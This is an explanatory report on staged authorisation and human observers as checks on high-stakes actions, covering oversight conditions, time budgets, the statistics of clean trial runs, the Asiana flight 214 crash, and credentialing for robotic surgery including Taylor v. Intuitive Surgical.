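# Staged authorisation and human observers as checks on high-stakes actions by people and machines

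## How staged authorisation works and what an observer must be able to do

In many countries a learner driver practises in a car with dual controls, which give the instructor in the passenger seat a brake pedal and often a clutch. The learner drives in real traffic while the instructor is ready to stop the car. Lessons begin in quiet streets and move on to roundabouts and fast roads as the learner improves. A learner who passes the test gets a licence, which a court can later take away.

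In staged authorisation, an authority grants permission to act in steps, each wider than the last and each depending on evidence from the one before. Each step, or stage, has its own limits on what the actor may do and its own kind of supervision. The actor may be a person, such as a trainee pilot, or a machine, such as a driverless car. An observer is a qualified person who watches or reviews the actor's work and has the means to stop or correct it. Stopping or correcting the work is called an intervention. Airlines, hospitals, regulators and armed forces use such schemes where an action can kill, injure or do lasting damage. Nobody can learn these jobs entirely outside the real world, and learning them there by unchecked trial and error would be too dangerous.

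### The usual order of stages

McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, describe the sequence they expect for an autonomous machine at a working site, such as a shuttle on a university campus. The operator commissions it through pilots and trials, runs it by remote control (perhaps with partial autonomy), then lets it work fully autonomously, and finally withdraws it from service. Other fields divide the sequence differently, and some leave out steps. A full version starts with simulation and shadow mode, moves to live action under an observer, then to action that is reviewed or sampled afterwards, and finally to independent operation. It also includes a way to return to earlier stages.

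Nothing real is at stake in simulation, so a trainer can repeat an engine fire until the trainee can handle it. No other stage can produce rare emergencies on demand. But a simulator contains only the situations its builders thought to include, so a clean record in it is weak evidence of how the trainee would handle others.

Shadow mode means running a system on live data while its outputs have no effect, so that evaluators can compare them with what people or older systems did. A human trainee can do much the same by writing down a decision before the senior colleague announces theirs. The cases are now real, with the usual mix of ordinary and odd, but the shadow decisions still have no consequences. If the system would have turned left where the driver turned right, everything afterwards follows from the right turn, so no one learns how the left turn would have ended. When the two disagree,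 somebody also has to investigate which was right.

Live action under an observer produces those consequences, including other people's reactions. It also makes the record harder to interpret, because an observer who intervenes stops an error before anyone sees what it would have led to, and because people often act more carefully when watched.

After that, supervision usually decreases. Reviewers may check every action before it takes effect (prior review), every action afterwards (later review), or only a random share (sampling). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), points out that because sampling is retrospective, harm may already have happened when a reviewer finds it, and an error affecting someone whose case isn't sampled may go unnoticed. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*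 (2026) gives 10% of the logs as an example of a sampling rate. If 10,000 actions include ten errors, reviewers should expect a 10% sample to contain one of them.

Independent operation produces by far the most experience, but each action gets the least scrutiny. Errors at this stage come to light through accidents or complaints, if at all, so it is important to be able to restrict authorisation again. McDermid and Parsons give the example of a site that bars a machine from certain areas after someone finds a fault in its autonomy. Under the stricter EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design, and nobody should put it into production until the risks are under control.

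Operators often have to support a move to a new stage with a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. McDermid and Parsons assume that a machine will arrive with a generic safety case from its maker, and they think a separate one for the particular site is unlikely. Because a safety case covers only its stated use, the site's managers then have to work out whether evidence from elsewhere applies to their ramps, staff and patchy radio signal.

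### What an observer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have causal power (they can take an action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and the remedy), self-control (they can choose that action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (they want to avert the harm). On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An observer who had no way to stop the harm, or no way of knowing when to act, therefore wasn't responsible for it, even if their organisation blames them.

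An observer must see the relevant facts, be competent to judge them, have enough time, have an effective way to stop the action, and be free and willing to use it.

To see the facts, an observer must have the relevant cues available, detect them and interpret them correctly, according to Gaube, Langer and colleagues in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), argues that the observer's knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system under supervision. For example, a judge who receives a recommended sentence from a computer still has the case law. If everything the observer knows comes from the system, control may be an illusion and the human simply clicks "OK".

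People become less competent at tasks they rarely perform, and an observer gets less practice as the machine improves. McDermid's example is highly automated driving, where a once familiar manoeuvre becomes rare and the driver may no longer perform it well when it is suddenly necessary.

Sterz and colleagues warn that the means of stopping an action can be "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default.

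It is harder to check whether observers are free and willing to intervene than whether they have a button to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to overrule it. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidelines held them back, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues add that someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand, which is a subtler deterrent. The EDPS checklist therefore asks for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system on suspicion without fear of reprisal.

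Even a willing observer may be unable to stay attentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) illustrates self-control with someone who isn't tired or drunk, but Sterz and colleagues extend it to jobs so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Psychologists distinguish the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, from automation complacency, in which people become less attentive when monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. A long record of experiments supports both effects, and neither is a matter of bad character.

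The related idea of meaningful human control came out of the political debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis with two necessary conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises the second, "tracing", as requiring one or more humans who can control the system and who bear moral responsibility for what it does. A designer or regulator can meet this condition from a distance, so the concept is wider than an observer ready to intervene, and also harder to test. Calvert reports long-standing complaints that it is unclear how to apply the concept.

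The European Union's AI Act has turned part of this into law. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The list covers most of the conditions above but does not include time.

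### The time budget

An observer can meet every other condition and still be too late. The time budget sets what the observer needs against the interval between the moment a danger can first be noticed and the moment it can no longer be averted:

time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time available

In the instructor example, suppose the car is doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a child steps out 30 metres ahead. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. The brakes must take effect within the first 16 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds. If an alert instructor takes 0.3 seconds to notice the child, 0.3 to understand and decide, and 0.2 to press the pedal, and the brakes need another 0.1, the total is 0.9 seconds and the car stops in time. But an instructor is there to let the learner drive. If the instructor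 first waits half a second to see whether the learner will brake, the total is 1.4 seconds and the car hits the child.

Only observers have that delay, because they respond not just to the danger, as a driver does, but also to the actor's failure to deal with it, which shows later. At 30 km/h the same calculation gives 3 seconds instead of 1.2, so the instructor has time to wait. A limit on speed, area or dose in an early stage can therefore give the observer more time, as well as reducing the damage from an error.

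Very short windows also undermine the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too little time to find out what is going on, and that an override available only for a split second may give a person no causal power at all. When there is too little time for a person to intervene, McDermid advises moving human control to the earlier decision whether to deploy the system. If switching the system off is safe, engineers can build in an automated off switch, as stock exchanges do when they suspend trading in a share whose price leaves a set range. If switching it off is dangerous, the system has to keep working until it reaches a state of minimum risk. A car may need some tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need days to reach port. Engineers then have to show that the machinery, rather than a person, can keep the system safe.

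### Watching and approving

Observers do two rather different jobs. One watches continuously and steps in when something goes wrong; the other sits between a proposal and its execution and approves it case by case. Calvert takes from the weapons literature a similar contrast between "supervised autonomy", in which humans monitor at all times and intervene when required, and "denied autonomy", in which a human controls every critical event. (A further option, "boxed autonomy", confines the system to an operational box.)

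An action goes ahead if a watcher does nothing, but waits if an approver does nothing. Waiting is safer unless delay is itself harmful, as it is in an emergency ward. In theory, the approver also has more time to decide, since the action waits for an answer. In practice, the queue limits that time. An approver who gets 480 requests in eight hours has one minute for each.

Approvers typically fail by agreeing to a proposal without examining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely formal when the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time, authority or a means of changing the outcome, and recommends directing attention to the decisions with greater potential impact. Seeing a machine's proposal also influences the reviewer's judgement. Sterz and colleagues describe how a high risk score for a defendant draws a judge towards a high estimate and makes the judge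 selectively notice information that agrees with it. One partial remedy is to show reviewers the machine's answer only after they have reached their own.

Agreement rates alone cannot show whether this has happened. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean that the system was good or that the officers were inattentive. To tell which, an auditor would have to look at the cases where the system was wrong.

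### What a run of clean trials proves

Authorities often widen permission after a run of trials without failure, so it matters how much such a run can prove. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) considered this question for surgeons who report no complications. They recommended a formula they credit to Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If n independent trials show no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

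The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with the record, at the 95% level, is the one that gives such a run a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for n above 30.

After 250 clean trials, the failure rate may still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. An error that occurs once in 1,000 actions has about a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of not appearing in those trials. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. Many dangerous activities will never have a trial stage that long.

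Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble later use, and if someone can recognise a failure. A hundred drives on the same sunny road, for example, are not a hundred independent trials. A software update arguably restarts the count, at least for the functions it affects.

The upper bound is a poor best guess of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the record with what people already know about the event, because "it is better to be candid than conservative", and warns that upper bounds can backfire when analysts use them in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the nominal 5% implies. Prior knowledge is often more useful to a licensing authority than the record. A new model of a familiar brake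 comes with decades of experience, though there may be very little for a new kind of software.

### What a second person adds

If the actor makes an error at rate p and the observer catches a share d of the errors in time, the rate that remains is

p × (1 − d)

If 1% of actions would go wrong without an observer (p) and the observer stops 90% of those (d), one action in 1,000 still goes wrong, instead of one in 100. This leaves out the harm observers do by interfering with actions that were fine, which can be considerable if they are too quick to intervene.

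The formula holds only if d is the catch rate for the errors that actually occur. The EDPS checklist recommends planting artificial anomalies in the operator's work and recording accuracy and speed, which is a sensible way to estimate d. Suppose operators catch 95% of the planted errors. If half of the real errors resemble the planted ones and the other half are subtler, with only 30% of those caught, the true d is 62.5%. At p = 1%, the residual rate is then 0.375%, more than seven times the 0.05% calculated from the test.

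Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), objects that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In this report's terms, they assume a high d that nobody has measured. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and cite studies in which operators did identify a machine's errors. Such mixed results are a reason to measure d for each job.

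Shared information lowers d because it makes the observer wrong in the same cases as the actor. If a parked van hides a cyclist from the learner, it probably hides the cyclist from the instructor too. A doctor who checks a prescription against the same out-of-date medication list used to write it will find no discrepancy. Shared assumptions have a similar effect. Two people who learned from the same manual that a certain alarm is usually false will both ignore it when it is true. In all these cases, the observer may be excellent on average but catch almost none of the errors the actor misses.

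The same reasoning applies to adding a second observer. Two people who each catch 80% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, but 20%, the same as one person alone, if they miss the same errors. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between a second reviewer who confirms or challenges the first one's decision and two reviewers who judge in parallel without knowing each other's answer, so that the first judgement doesn't bias the second. Article 14 requires something close to parallel review for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

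Suppose a trainee completes 250 supervised actions and no one comes to harm. The rule of three puts the rate of harm below 1.2%, but that is the combined rate for the trainee and the observer, p × (1 − d), where p is the trainee's error rate and d is the share of errors the observer catches. If d is 90%, the trainee's own error rate could be as high as 12%, and the public would be exposed to that rate once the observer left. To estimate p, an authority has to count every intervention as an error by the trainee, and even that count misses errors neither of them noticed.

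## An airline captain in training: Asiana flight 214

Airline pilots finish learning a new aircraft with paying passengers on board. A pilot moving to another large type first studies its systems in ground school, then trains in a full-flight simulator, where an examiner tests them. After passing, the pilot flies scheduled flights beside an instructor, who has a full set of controls and is legally in command. This stage, called line training or operating experience, ends with a line check, in which a check captain assesses the trainee on an ordinary flight. After that, the pilot flies with regular crews but still takes simulator tests for the rest of their career. Anyone who fails one goes back to training.

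On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of the 291 passengers died. A captain in training was flying the Boeing 777, with an instructor at the second set of controls.

### What the earlier stages had covered

Regulators accept simulator time in place of flight time largely because some lessons are too dangerous to teach in the air. Crews have died practising engine failures in real airliners. Simulator time can replace flight time only if the skills carry over to the real aircraft, so regulators also set standards for simulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades full-flight simulators from level A to level D. A level D simulator has a full-size replica of the cockpit, a wide view outside and a platform that moves along and around all three axes, and it reproduces the aircraft's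 characteristic sounds and vibrations. Its operator must also show that it responds to the controls as the real aircraft did in flight tests, within set tolerances.

Pilots in the United States and abroad do most of their training for a new aircraft type in simulators, according to Michigan Public (2013). *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the trainee on flight 214 had 9,684 flight hours and had been a captain on the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. He began training as a 777 captain in March 2013, finished ground school and simulator training by the end of May, and started flying passengers under supervision on 16 June. South Korean rules required 20 flights and 60 hours of supervised flying, and he had completed eight flights and 33.5 hours before flight 214.

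All his approaches on those eight flights had used the instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide an aircraft sideways and vertically towards the runway. At San Francisco the vertical beam was out of service, so he had to judge the descent largely by eye. The rules for line training didn't require him to practise that. He had done so in the simulator, but according to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the practice was unlike the approach he faced at San Francisco. The eight clean flights were therefore no evidence that he could judge a descent largely by eye. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that at a later hearing Asiana's chief 777 pilot couldn't explain why the approach had made the trainee anxious, and pointed to the trainee's nearly 10,000 hours of flying.

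Pilots also still have much to learn about automation after simulator training. William Bramble, one of the NTSB's investigators, cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots didn't feel fully comfortable with their aircraft's automatic flight system until they had flown passengers for about three months. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact* that the same pilots attributed about 42% of what they knew about the system to line flying.

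Three instructors who had already flown with the trainee disagreed about him. One rated him above average, and another thought nothing stood out. The third found him disorganised and worried that he wasn't taking criticism seriously, but wasn't overly concerned because he knew more supervised flights would follow. Observers can be less likely to act on their doubts when they know that later checks remain.

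The instructor on flight 214 had 12,307 flight hours, 3,208 of them on the 777. He had qualified as an instructor on 12 June and had never before supervised a trainee on a passenger flight. A relief first officer, whom the NTSB calls the observer, sat on the jump seat behind the instructor and the trainee. He had no controls and could only speak up.

### The last two minutes

An aircraft normally approaches a runway on a path that slopes down at 3 degrees. Flight 214 was about 400 feet above that path at 5 nautical miles from the runway, a little under two minutes before it crashed. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later flew from the same point in a simulator and could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. When they started on the correct path, they consistently stabilised it by 500 feet within those limits.

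To lose height, the trainee selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft towards the altitude the crew has set. He had set 3,000 feet in case they had to go around (abandon the landing and climb for another attempt). The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the system began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

That put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle can adjust engine power to maintain a chosen speed, but in HOLD it leaves the levers where they are. HOLD appeared on both pilots' displays, but none of the three men noticed. The trainee hadn't announced the mode he selected, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

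On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning the instructor's back on. If both had been off at once, the autothrottle would incidentally have started controlling speed again. The two pilots remembered doing this, but the aircraft's recorder showed that the instructor's flight director had stayed on.

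Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces the NTSB's timed record of what followed. A row of lights beside the runway looks white from above the correct path and red from below.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | Four white lights: much too high. Descent rate 1,500 feet a minute |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed on target, engines at idle, descent rate 1,200 feet a minute |
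| 30 | about 400 | 134 | Instructor: "on glide path sir" |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Three red lights: slightly low |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Four red lights: much too low |
| 18 | 200 | about 120 | Instructor notices the low speed, by his own account; about two seconds later he says "it's low" |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Caution alarm sounds |
| 7 | about 90 | about 110 | Instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
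| 3 | 39 | 103 | Control column shakes to warn of a stall; a second later the instructor calls "go around" |
| 0 | seawall | 106 | Impact, with the engines close to full power |

The relief first officer called "sink rate, sir" three times before the aircraft reached 500 feet, because it was descending faster than the 1,000 feet a minute that Asiana allowed below 1,000 feet. The pilots responded slowly but did reduce the descent rate.

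Asiana's procedures required a stable approach at 500 feet, which the aircraft reached 35 seconds before impact. The engines needed several seconds to speed up from idle, and tests showed that a go-around would probably have succeeded if the crew had begun it 11 seconds before impact. The crew therefore had 24 seconds to notice the danger, understand it, decide and act. Bramble estimates that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed. He pushed the levers forward 11 seconds after that.

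17 (notice) + 11 (understand, decide and act) + 11 (take effect) = 39 seconds needed, against 35 available

He was about four seconds late. The alarm did not help, because it sounded just as the last chance of a successful go-around was passing. Its designers intended it to prevent stalls in cruise, where an aircraft has plenty of height to recover.

Even checking the speed at 500 feet might not have alerted him, because the aircraft was just then slowing through exactly 137 knots, the target. The engines were the better clue, since they were idling at 24% on the usual scale when a stable approach needed about 56%.

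### Why the instructor acted late

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) attributes the poor monitoring of speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The crew believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they paid less attention to it. They were also busy, because they had been too high and too fast and now had to slow down, set the flaps and lose height at the same time, while the instructor also handled the landing clearance and the checklist. Fatigue was a factor too, as it was about half past three in the morning in Seoul.

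The trainee thought that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed, and this mistake was widespread. After the crash, investigators asked other Asiana instructors how the system would behave in similar circumstances, and some gave wrong answers or didn't know. One learned only after the accident that the autothrottle's HOLD mode gave no protection against low speed. A contract simulator instructor, who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006, didn't know this until Boeing updated a manual in 2012. An observer who shares the trainee's mistake has little reason to check the speed.

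The NTSB attributes the further delay after the pilots noticed the problem to surprise, unclear communication and confusion about roles. When the instructor saw 120 knots, he wondered whether the autothrottle had failed. He said "it's low", which could have meant the speed or the height. The trainee apparently took it to mean the height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. Each pilot thought it was the other's job to start a go-around, possibly because the company's policies were inconsistent.

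The instructor had opportunities to correct the trainee much earlier. Almost three minutes before impact, he remarked that they seemed "a little high", and the trainee had to ask whether he meant too high. The NTSB concluded that the trainee needed more active coaching. It also found a gap in the instructor's own training, since Asiana had never had an experienced instructor watch him supervise a trainee on a passenger flight. His simulator sessions as a future instructor had been very structured, which is poor preparation for dealing with a trainee who does something unexpected.

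The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana recommended that an experienced instructor supervise each new instructor on training flights until the new instructor is proficient. It also called for more manual flying, because Asiana's policy had been to use automation as much as possible. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA called for better training on the 777's autothrottle, a review of the system's design, and standards for a low-energy alarm suited to each phase of flight. The alarm would have to account for height and engine response time so that it sounds early enough for pilots to act. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

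### Rank and national culture

Some commentators blamed the crash on deference to rank, and on Korean culture in particular. There is some evidence of deference. KQED reported that the trainee had suggested to investigators that deference to the instructor made him reluctant to start a go-around. According to Wings' *San Francisco crash highlights cockpit culture flaws*, he also went without sunglasses because he thought it impolite to wear them beside his instructor, and the relief first officer admitted that he had at first said nothing about the descent rate. Albright, a pilot himself, argues that the culture at Korean airlines discourages junior crew from speaking up and that the crash was one of many similar accidents.

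The accounts disagree about who deferred to whom. Albright considers the trainee senior because he had joined Asiana two years earlier, and thinks the other two were reluctant to correct him. KQED says the trainee deferred to the instructor, who was older, had more hours and was in command. Deference is a weak explanation if it works equally well in both directions. The relief first officer did speak up three times, and the other two responded.

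The technical errors weren't peculiar to Koreans either. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed to find that the autothrottle on a Boeing 787, which uses essentially the same logic as the 777's, didn't maintain speed in HOLD. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt cited this case in a separate statement and considered such misunderstandings fairly common. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* also warned that other experienced pilots could make the same errors. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists five contributing factors, including the instructor's inadequate supervision, but national culture is not among them.

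A training flight can itself make a pilot more deferential. The trainee raised the nose because, he told investigators, he was afraid he would fail the flight if the lights went to four reds. Bramble thought that instruction had blurred the two men's roles, with the instructor initiating more of the actions and the trainee deferring more than usual. That could happen on a training flight in any country. The NTSB's findings explain the delay without reference to culture, though one crash can't show that culture made no difference.

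### Late takeovers and fixed limits

Flight instructors have to decide how long to let a mistake run. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the choice as stepping in at once or giving the student another second or so to fly out of trouble. A student whose instructor always steps in early never learns to recover, and the instructor never finds out whether the student can. Experienced instructors can often wait longer safely because they see a problem coming long before the student does. The instructor on flight 214 doesn't seem to have deliberately waited in the last half minute, since he hadn't noticed the speed for about half of it. His gentle remarks three minutes out look more like an attempt to let the trainee work out the problem.

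Figures on late takeovers are hard to find, partly because there is no accident to count when an instructor takes over in time. A close precedent is Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737 that crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in February 2009, killing nine people. The first officer was in line training, the captain was his instructor, and a third pilot was on the jump seat as an extra safeguard. A faulty altimeter had caused the autothrottle to reduce the engines to idle, and none of the three noticed the falling speed in time. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the first officer began to push the thrust levers forward when the stall warning came, but the captain took control, which apparently interrupted him. The autothrottle then pulled the levers back, and full power did not come until nine seconds after the warning. Even a prompt takeover can delay recovery if the two pilots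 haven't settled who does what.

The quality of instruction varies too. At many flight schools, new instructors take the job mainly to build hours and leave when an airline hires them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. After an inadequately trained pilot crashed in Hawaii in 2019, killing all 11 people on board, the NTSB asked the FAA to monitor the effectiveness of flight instructors more closely. The weakness in that case was in the teaching rather than in an instructor's failure to take over.

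Airlines try to remove some of the judgement by fixing in advance the conditions that require a go-around. At 500 feet on a visual approach, an Asiana aircraft had to be on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing, with a suitable power setting and a descent rate of no more than 1,000 feet a minute. Flight 214 did not meet the power and descent rate criteria, so the rule required a go-around, and nobody had to work out why the engines were idling or whether the trainee would recover. A go-around at 500 feet would have begun 24 seconds before the last moment at which one could have worked. As the approach continued, the speed fell more than 5 knots below target and four red lights showed, and each of these also required a go-around.

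Crews seldom follow such rules. The NTSB cited industry statistics, as of 2014, showing that pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. If the 500-foot rule were the only safeguard, it would stop about 3% of them. Crews provide more protection than that figure suggests, because they correct many of these approaches on the way down, but breaking the rule is normal. It also usually ends well, so pilots learn from experience that they can break it without consequences. Going around uses fuel, causes delay and adds to the crew's workload, and airline pilots rarely do it outside the simulator.

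A stricter rule wouldn't solve this. An airline can make the existing rule easier for crews to follow by letting either pilot call a go-around, requiring the other to carry it out, and promising not to hold a go-around against a trainee. It can also check whether crews comply, because flight recorders store speed, height and power on every approach, including those that end in a safe landing.

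## Surgeons learning to operate with a robot

Hospitals leave more to the supervisor's judgement than airlines do. A junior doctor gets permission for one task at a time. In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate formalised this old practice with entrustable professional activities (EPAs). An EPA is a defined piece of clinical work, such as leading a ward round or removing an appendix, that a supervisor can observe and eventually hand over. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes EPAs, which describe the work, from competencies, which describe the learner. A trainee may therefore be allowed to remove an appendix alone but still need close supervision for a bowel operation.

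### Levels of trust

*Proposed definition of competencies for surgical neuro-oncology training* describes a five-level scale as common. At level 1 the trainee only observes. At level 2 the trainee practises under direct supervision, with the supervisor in the room, and at level 3 under indirect supervision, with the supervisor further away. At level 4 the trainee works unsupervised, and at level 5 the trainee supervises others.

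*Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities* describes a Taiwanese scheme for radiation technologists that divides the middle of the scale more finely. The trainee first does the task together with a supervisor (2a), then alone while the supervisor stands by (2b). Under indirect supervision, the supervisor checks every item (3a), then only the key items (3b), then key items only if needed (3c). Checking only key items directs effort to where an error would do most harm, but unlike random sampling, it never finds errors in the other items. The general idea also appears outside the health professions, as in Utah's proposal for a "digital residency" for AI.

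Most decisions about how far to trust a trainee are informal. A supervisor who sends a student to question a 29-year-old with a cough must decide whether to go along or just listen to the student's report afterwards. The supervisor may decide differently if the patient is 49 and has chest pain. This example comes from *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, which notes that supervisors often make such decisions implicitly and under pressure from the needs of the service. On a busy day, a trainee may get more independence than their record justifies. A programme director or committee usually decides on formal promotion, after collecting supervisors' ratings over months.

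It is hard to tell how reliable these judgements are, because no agreed standard exists to check them against. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports that there is no gold standard for how or when to entrust a task. Programmes rely on formal criteria such as graduation, and on trainees' self-assessments and supervisors' assessments. The paper's own checklist gave no clear threshold between levels. In *When to trust our learners?* (2018), Duijn, Welink and colleagues, including ten Cate, still considered it an open question what information the decision should be based on.

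Some supervisors may not have watched the trainee do the task. On the rating form in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors therefore first state whether they directly observed the student with patients. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* recommends that several assessors observe each activity over time. This should reduce the effect of one lenient supervisor, but not the effect of all of them watching the same easy cases. Honest assessors can also disagree widely, as the three instructors did about the trainee on flight 214.

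### How hospitals authorise robotic surgery

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments that enter the patient through small incisions. The machine makes no surgical decisions. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*.

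Many surgeons learning to use the robot are established and already do the same operation by other means. Under the guidelines reviewed in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, they start with online modules and a simulator, then practise on inanimate models, animals or cadavers. They then operate on patients while a proctor, an experienced robotic surgeon, attends. If these operations go well, the hospital grants independent privileges, meaning permission to perform that kind of robotic operation there without a proctor. Some hospitals grant provisional privileges first. The requirements collected in *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* also include at least 20 open and laparoscopic (keyhole) operations in the past year, with acceptable results.

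Surgeons usually perform only a few proctored operations. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites the Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons, which recommends at least three to five before independent practice, then 20 to 24 operations a year to keep privileges. Published learning curves, meaning the number of operations a surgeon needs before results level off, are much longer. They vary depending on whether researchers measure operating time, complications or the surgeon's own confidence. The same review reports figures from over 150 cases down to 12 to 15 for selected procedures. The low figures were for surgeons with keyhole experience, simulator training and structured proctoring. In gynaecology, *Recommendations for a standardised educational program in robot assisted gynaecological surgery* found studies that put proficiency at between 10 and 100 procedures.

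Three to five operations are weak evidence of competence by themselves. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers, but the full formula gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 63% after three clean operations and 45% after five, all with a proctor present. Nobody thinks an experienced surgeon fails that often, so the confidence must come from the surgeon's earlier career and the simulator. The proctored cases mostly serve to reveal gross unfitness.

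Hospitals have little evidence for the number of proctored cases they choose. According to the *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)*, many use that number as a stand-in for proficiency, and no data link the credentialing process to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. Still, the gap between three cases and 100 doesn't prove that hospitals stop proctoring too early, since a surgeon can be safe long before reaching their best.

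Scoring each operation is a better method in principle. In the European programme described in *Short-term clinical outcomes of a European training programme for robotic colorectal surgery*, organisers encouraged surgeons to complete at least 30 hours of simulation first. The surgeon and proctor then each filled in an assessment form after every supervised case, and the proctor used the scores to decide how many more the surgeon needed. The gynaecology consensus likewise recommends basing certification mainly on assessed competence. Scores still depend on the proctor's judgement and have the same weaknesses as EPA ratings, but slow learners get more supervision than fast ones.

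### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

On 9 September 2008, a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove the prostate of Fred Taylor, who had cancer. It was the surgeon's first robotic operation without a proctor. These facts come from Justice Owens's (2017) majority opinion for the state Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*.

The surgeon had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals over 15 years. The hospital gave him privileges to operate with the robot on the basis of two proctored operations, the number Intuitive required. One other hospital in the state required three, and another required four. Experts at the trial testified that surgeons don't gain confidence with the device until they have done 150 to 250 procedures. Judge Melnick (2015), in the earlier appeals-court opinion, *Josette Taylor, Estate Of Fred E Taylor, Deceased V Intuitive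 Surgical Inc*, adds that the surgeon had watched more than ten robotic operations and that Intuitive itself estimated it takes 20 to 30 procedures before a surgeon feels comfortable.

Intuitive advised surgeons to begin their unproctored work with simple cases. Taylor's was not one:

| Intuitive's advice | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
| Body mass index below 30 | 39 |
| No earlier lower abdominal surgery | Three earlier operations |
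| Patient tilted steeply, head down | Not in the steep position, because of his weight |

The surgeon knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate". According to Melnick, the surgeon had told Taylor that he was just starting with the technique, and Taylor agreed to begin with the robot and convert to open surgery if anything became unsafe.

During the operation, Taylor's rectal wall tore, and another surgeon had to repair it. Taylor then suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent, with a colostomy bag and unable to walk unaided. He died about four years later. One doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death, but the other side disputed this.

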